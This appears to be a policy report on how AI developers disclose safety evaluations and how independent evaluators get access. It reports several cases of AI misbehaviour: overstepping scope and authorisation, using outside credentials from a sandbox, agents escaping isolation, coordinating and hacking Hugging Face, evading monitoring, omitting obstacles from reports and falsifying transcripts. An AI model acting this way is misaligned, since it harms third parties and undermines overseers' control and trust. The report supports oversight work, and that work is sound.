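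This version is longer and less reassuring. The developer still hasn't detected a meaningful uplift, but the confidence interval reaches 15 points, so the study can't rule one out. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points, the developer would need about 63 people in each group to exclude a 10-point uplift with the same averages. An outsider could work that out from the new version and could ask AISI whether the developer named the threshold beforehand, but could do neither with Meta's sentence.

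### Other guidance and standard records

ISED's guidance applies to evaluations of all kinds and is much less detailed than STREAM. Under it, evaluators should explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, and the uncertainty in the results. They should also disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commercial relationship with the developer.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for every published result. They have also built a website that fills in the records automatically where it can. Much of the information comes from a shared data format called Every Eval Ever. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the format's four blocks, which cover who produced a result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. The website flags results that lack the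 settings needed for a rerun, benchmarks with thin documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that differ between sources. It shows researchers the names of the missing fields, while policymakers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

All three proposals call for reports to state what a test measures, how it is scored, which model the testers used and under what settings, and who is responsible for the result. They treat a score without this context as insufficient for a decision. The proposals differ mainly in how much they require. Only STREAM calls for reports to say how long staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed. The Evaluation Cards website accepts incomplete records and shows readers the gaps, which makes it easier to adopt but puts less pressure on developers.

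Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting that Reuel and colleagues consider necessary for a rerun. Most of these gaps involved two basic settings, the limit on the length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. The field for a plan registered in advance was empty for every benchmark. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.

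Another of the website's findings is that, where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases. Different test set-ups may explain this, but the calculation does not account for sampling error, and on a short test two honest evaluators' scores could easily differ that much by chance.

There is also less guidance for some of the most important tests. STREAM doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards or studies of human uplift. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard tests and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Much of the advice would still apply to Zero Energy, which tested agents, but a checklist designed for exam questions wouldn't prompt evaluators to report problems such as a misconfigured router.

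### Details that should stay private

Some details an outsider would want would also help an attacker. A full account of a biological test might identify the hardest step in making a weapon and the prompts that got a model to help with it. Other details, such as harmless test questions, would spoil the test if published, because developers could train on them.

Evaluators can often remove the dangerous details and keep what the reader needs. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question with the pathogen and the modification blacked out. The reader can still see that it asks for a step-by-step protocol, assumes a high-security laboratory and is of about average difficulty for the test. One example reveals little of a private test and can be very informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons but gave no example, and Reed and colleagues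 could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed sorting the details by reader. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers:

| Who may see it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, who took part, the models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
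| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, detailed interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Only those who need it to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The tiers can change depending on the result. If testers find a weakness that attackers could exploit, they might withhold even the model's name until the developer has fixed the weakness. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the public may learn little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need the detail to test the claim. This makes sense, but it means that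 the public learns least about the most dangerous models, and that a sudden lack of detail could be a clue that the result was bad.

The Forum and STREAM differ most clearly on elicitation. STREAM calls for a detailed public account of the prompts, tools and further training. The Forum would share these details only with trusted networks, although it concedes that many experts disagree. It would let the public see rough measures of effort, such as the number of hours spent. These measures are better than nothing, but testers may learn less from 500 hours with a poor method than from 50 with a good one.

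When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show them to an independent body, such as AISI, and print that body's statement in the report. Under STREAM, the developer gets the same credit as if it had published them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) would also limit what a developer can claim. It proposes rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but the principle would also suit system cards. A claim gets full weight if others can rerun the test, and somewhat less if only confidential reviewers can see the evidence. If nobody outside can see it, the developer may mention the test but may not use it to argue that the model is below a threshold or safe to release.

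## What do developers publish, and why do they leave results out?

In late 2026, the leading American developers publish four kinds of document about what their models can do. System cards report the tests of a single release. Risk reports cover a whole company over several months, including models it has not released. Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are standing policies that set capability thresholds. Online result pages present system cards in a form the developer can correct and extend.

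Some of these documents are very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has more than 200 pages. (Both names refer to the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone.) Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed to have become too easy. Anthropic may well be right, but developers should make such judgements about a test before they see the score.

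Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It is 186 pages long, and a new edition appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The section on misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, is close to a safety case. It makes eight main claims, including that the analysis of threats is sufficient, and lists ways the argument could fail. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with that change.

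The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated another passage as more serious. In that passage, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Most of the coverage was about the misalignment rating instead. Few people may read even a frank disclosure when it appears in a document that long.

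Developers also revise what they have published. In the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) noted on September 22 that it had updated some tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists the corrections the company made a day after publication, including the removal of a quotation that came from a different model. Without such notes, readers who saved the original would not know that it had been changed.

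### The latest documents side by side

The table uses the newest information on each point. Some of Anthropic's entries come from the September card for version 5.1 and others from the November release of version 5.2, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

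| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which thresholds has the model reached? | Mythos 5.1: the lower of two for chemical and biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement |
| Who tested it from outside? | Mythos 5.2: AISI, METR and Frontier Design | GPT-6.2 Astra: AISI and SecureBio |
| Did anyone test it without safeguards? | Yes; for 5.1, each section of the card states which version Anthropic used | Yes, SecureBio and AISI did |
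| What bad news did the developer publish? | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models | GPT-6.2 Astra was likelier than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and better at evading monitoring in some tests |
| What did it publish about an unreleased model? | A test score for Model 2 | Reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, without figures |

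Both companies publish results that embarrass them, and Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement. The contents list of the same card shows that OpenAI separates the tests it used to decide each rating from those it includes only for information. This helps readers see which evidence mattered.

But the two sets of results are hard to compare. Each company defines its own thresholds and decides whether its own model has reached them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision on automated AI research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The companies also run different tests. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), and the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent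 of them. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 21 percent, so this looks like a large improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card instead covers, for example, whether the model uses a tempting shortcut that testers plant in a hard hacking problem. These results don't show which company's model is better behaved. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz proposed that every developer should run every safety test that any of them runs.

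An outside tester's own report can add detail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA suppliers' screening, although it was supposed to. With all safeguards on, it always refused. SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. SecureBio published this on December 2, fifteen days after the model's release.

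Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, so early users had no safety results to read. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a detailed account of the training method and let anyone download the model, but it reported no tests of whether R1 could help with weapons or hacking. American companies tend to report such tests but withhold training details. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published a long system card but not the model's size, architecture, training data or methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek's omission did less harm than the same omission by Anthropic would, because outsiders could run the missing tests on R1 themselves.

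### Scores for disclosure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting methods already in other companies' frameworks.

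The frameworks scored especially low on stating how much risk is acceptable, with every company below 25 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many promises included phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it almost impossible to show that a company broke its promise. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why.

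These scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The criteria are demanding and come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped write the rating. Anthropic has since changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so its 34 percent score applies to an older version of its framework.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more subjects, including training data and energy use. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and DeepSeek 32. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

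Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' disclosures in 2025 and complained that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, used methods that were not standardised, and reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Anthropic and OpenAI now test both with and without safeguards much more often, but their methods are still not standardised.

### Why should silence count as bad news?

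In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that good companies will disclose even if no law requires it. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller can prove the true figure at no cost. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so sellers above 50 gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller is below 50 and assume 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, which lowers the assumption to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In the end, everyone publishes except a seller at zero, who has nothing to gain.

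Developers have reason to publish results on tests of everyday usefulness, because customers can try the models themselves and competitors report scores on the same tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. If a developer left out a test that all its competitors reported, customers would probably guess that its model had done badly.

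The argument is much weaker for safety results, mostly because outsiders can't verify them. If a developer that scores 10 can claim 90 without being caught, readers have no reason to believe a claim of 90, and an honest developer that scores 90 gains nothing by publishing it. Fear of leaks and lawsuits probably makes outright lies rare. But a developer can also raise its score by choosing favorable test conditions, which isn't lying and is harder to detect.

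Outsiders often don't know that a developer ran a test at all. Suppose only half of developers ran it, and the rest are silent because they have no result. A developer with a bad score can hide among them. Let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The untested half has an average quality of 50. In the tested half, a share of *t*/100 stays silent, with an average of *t*/2. Buyers assume that a silent developer has the average quality of all the silent ones, and at the point of indifference this must equal *t*:

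*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100)

The solution is about 41, so buyers will treat an undisclosed score as a 41, and every developer that scored lower can withhold its result. Even if 90 percent of developers ran the test, those scoring below 24 could withhold theirs.

The problem is worse when developers can choose which tests to report. If a developer runs five tests whose scores are pure chance, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes only the best score, it will report 83 on average. Readers who don't know about the other four tests will think the model is well above average.

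The argument also holds only if everyone agrees on what good news is. Anthropic advertised that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws. That result could be a reason for a security team to buy the model and for a regulator to restrict it. So when a developer doesn't publish a hacking test result, the model could have done badly or alarmingly well.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also criticized how it described its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays the Wall Street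 Journal's report, adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between such persistence and staying within bounds.

This is more than companies usually say about a cancelled product, but it offers little evidence. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and that the Journal's article did not name them. Jain's statement included no scores and did not specify the standard the model had to meet.

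The missing figures became more important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the safety overview of its model card, OpenAI reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. That sounds like one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was far worse, or perhaps its failure to stay within scope decided the matter. An outsider would need all three models' scores on the same tests to find out.

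OpenAI normally publishes details about a model when it releases it. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI promised more about its testing "in the model's system card at launch". A model that never launches gets no such card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance policy, covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases". An unreleased model can still matter if employees use it. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), Jain says OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but describes the "extremely high bar" as one for models it ships to users. A regulator might reasonably ask whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, and for what.

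Developers sometimes publish results for models they hold back. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never means to release, including Model 2, but its August risk report still included a score for Model 2. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also published a full system card for Mythos Preview, although, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), it had called Mythos too dangerous for the general public. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the unreleased Astra, one day after the company had reached that conclusion.

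All three disclosures were warnings, but they also showed customers and investors that the company had a very powerful model. The missing results for GPT-6.1 Astra would have shown mainly that a model misbehaved. The economic argument would lead us to expect developers to publish the first kind of result and leave out the second, but three cases are too few to establish that pattern.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not make it. Anyone who made the decision in OpenAI's place would first need the test results.

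### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

In a report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacts text that could help people misuse the model, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

The first ground is a good reason to withhold the details of a bioweapons test, but a much weaker reason to withhold scores on tests of honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names several of the company's tests for deception, including one with a broken search tool, so naming the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse would probably not have helped an attacker.

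Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that disclosing a test's individual questions makes it less valid, while disclosing its procedures makes it more valid. That is a reason to keep questions secret, but not to withhold results.

Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a model's architecture, because competitors could copy it and readers rarely need it to interpret a score. Withholding training data is harder to justify, because the data would help outsiders judge whether the model was trained on the test. Competitors can learn how far ahead a developer is even from a bare score, though Anthropic evidently accepted that disadvantage for Model 2. The main weakness of this reason is that the company decides for itself how much the public would benefit from disclosure, although someone else can check that decision. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed part of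 Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages that the public version leaves out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Legal risk also gives developers a reason to publish less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "we may consider pausing" to "we will pause", so a law meant to hold companies to their promises could make those promises vaguer. A published test result might also help someone who sues the developer. But a court may be able to order the company to hand over an unpublished result, so withholding it offers less protection than it seems to. Anthropic disclosed its eleven months without filters despite the legal risk.

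Suppose that, in the earlier model, publishing costs a seller the equivalent of *c* points of quality. The seller at the threshold *t* then gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so a cost of 10 points would keep every seller below 20 silent. For AI tests, most of the cost comes before publication. Esposito and Zhang point out that as models improve, only very hard questions still separate them, and few experts can write those. A company that buys such questions pays their full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it will buy fewer than would be best for society.

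That helps to explain why good tests are scarce, but not why a developer would withhold the results of tests it has already run. Writing a 200-page card for every exploratory model would waste effort, but for GPT-6.1 Astra, one paragraph would have been enough to name the two evaluations and give both models' scores and the threshold.

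## Can independent evaluators vouch for evidence that others may not see?

A developer with good reasons not to publish a result can still show it to an outsider. OpenAI could, for example, have given an evaluator the scores that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, and the evaluator could have told the public whether the scores supported the company's account. Investors already rely on a similar arrangement. A company's auditor sees contracts and bank statements that investors don't, and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

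Brundage and colleagues think the same approach would work for frontier AI. They note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read confidential files if its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They would also borrow the auditors' rule for refusals: if a developer withholds something without an adequate reason, the auditor should count that against it.

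The analogy with financial auditing is imperfect, because auditors there have detailed accounting rules to check against and a fairly settled idea of how large an error must be before it matters. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how much an AI model must change before it needs a new audit. Their group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators that would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits.

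### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit opinion need to know how thorough the audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors see | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, through an interface, and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
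| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about the models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
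| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader could conclude that standard methods didn't bring out the ability in that one system. The reader would learn nothing about other models the company uses internally, and would still have to trust most of the company's statements.

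At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, so the reader depends much less on the developer's word. But a sample can miss misleading results. If a developer reports 100 test results and five are misleading, an auditor who reruns ten at random has a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, and would have to rerun 45 to have a 95 percent chance. If the developer chooses the ten, it could leave out all five.

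A reader could rely on an AAL-3 conclusion unless the developer was willing to go to extraordinary lengths to deceive the auditors. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the developer would go to those lengths. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think a safety agreement between the United States and China might require it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought the top two levels might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

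### Levels of access

In the same month, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access that a developer can give an evaluator, whereas the AALs describe how far a reader can rely on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are meant to make that term concrete.

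| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask it questions and read its answers and reasoning, with safeguards on or off | The developer's standing instructions to the model, sensitive subjects in its training data, brief statements about the developer's own test results | At least 20 | Basic assurance, since evaluators will probably find only obvious problems |
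| AL2 | Also train it further, and see how probable it considered each word | Also a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and a harder test of its safeguards |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | Probably the most accurate assessment, with a better chance of detecting deliberate underperformance |

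The word probabilities available at AL2 sometimes let testers estimate how often a model gives a rare dangerous answer without waiting for one to appear. If the model gives such an answer once in a thousand attempts, testers may otherwise need thousands of runs to see it. This is probably much easier for a short answer than for a 15-hour hacking attempt.

Outside tests often fall short of even AL1. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, a fifth of the minimum. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who considered AL2 clearly within developers' reach. AL3 is riskier for developers because someone who can see a model's internal workings may be able to reconstruct parts of it. Sealed testing, in which the evaluator gets results without seeing the model, might eventually reduce that risk.

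### Evaluators inside the building

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such tests reveal little about how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

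*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when a single METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic. The researcher attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and METR reports that this revealed several new vulnerabilities. The exercise provides no assurance about the systems METR didn't attack.

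The next assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment while the company was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the models' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

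OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would have given the public a worse account.

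To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a good way to detect missing evidence, although the messages, like the transcripts, came from OpenAI.

The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, the break-in at OpenAI itself or the quality of the company's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators' 91-page analysis came out on the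 same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims, though a reader could easily take one report as confirmation of the other.

The investigators also had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years at an ordinary reading speed. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. The broad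 account still seems well supported because several kinds of record agree on it, but the descriptions of the agents' motives deserve more caution.

### One report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one about all four. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one very robust.

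The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, the report could include their private information only with their approval, and until they gave that approval, they could leave the project without anyone disclosing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its results.

METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and to avoiding obvious comparisons between companies. Omitting those claims is ordinary caution, but the missing comparisons are a greater loss, since a regulator would want to know if one of the four companies was much riskier than the others.

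### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports.

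CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. OpenAI announced an agreement with four assessors on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in one very large training run, Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models' inner workings during training.

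The table adds details from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo's terms at length.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| How many people, for how long? | Six, in what Anthropic's chief executive promised would be a continuing arrangement | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a follow-up planned |
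| What may they report on? | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Subjects agreed in advance with each assessor |
| What is off limits? | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Whom can they talk to? | Employees, who may share information as they would with a colleague working on the same risks | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's involvement |
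| Can the company stop publication? | No | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| What can it redact? | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say in public whether it agrees | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable; Apollo may explain the effect |

Anthropic's terms are better for readers on nearly every point, mainly because METR can follow up on problems that nobody foresaw. But these terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator in the top of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it conducts a narrow review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

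None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected to the limits on conversations, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

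According to its November announcement, OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. CNA's account of the Anthropic terms mentions no such right. A few weeks' delay is sensible while a developer fixes a security flaw. But the terms should include a time limit, because a delay past a model's release would keep the finding from the people who most need it.

### Do the missing passages matter?

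Suppose an evaluator writes that a developer monitors all its agents except those in one department, and the developer removes part of the sentence. Removing the department's name hides only a detail, but removing the whole exception leads readers to a false conclusion. Readers can't tell which was removed, but the evaluator has seen the full text and can state whether the missing part would change the conclusion, without revealing what was removed.

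METR puts this statement at the front of its reports. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they marked several exceptions in the text, including some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets.

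An evaluator can also list the private evidence it used. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR disclosed that it had seen the five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so that readers would know where they still had to trust METR.

These statements depend on the evaluator's judgement of what is important. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let companies remove interesting supporting details without noting each removal. Readers got even less from another exercise, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that the public got a broad summary of the 61-page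 report OpenAI received, and that the evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

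### How independent are the evaluators?

The usual worry about auditors is that their clients pay them. Brundage and colleagues would bar payments that depend on the result and limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. They doubt this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work, and companies in other industries have repeatedly caused problems by choosing their own auditors. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

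METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, but it does use their models for free. At OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 of credits in six days. NPR found a disclosure in which METR said that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

Even an evaluator with its own money and computers would need the developer to give it access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader can't know how the report would have read if OpenAI had been required to give them access. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits of large developers, which will make it harder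 to shut auditors out, but a company that picks its auditor can still replace one it dislikes.

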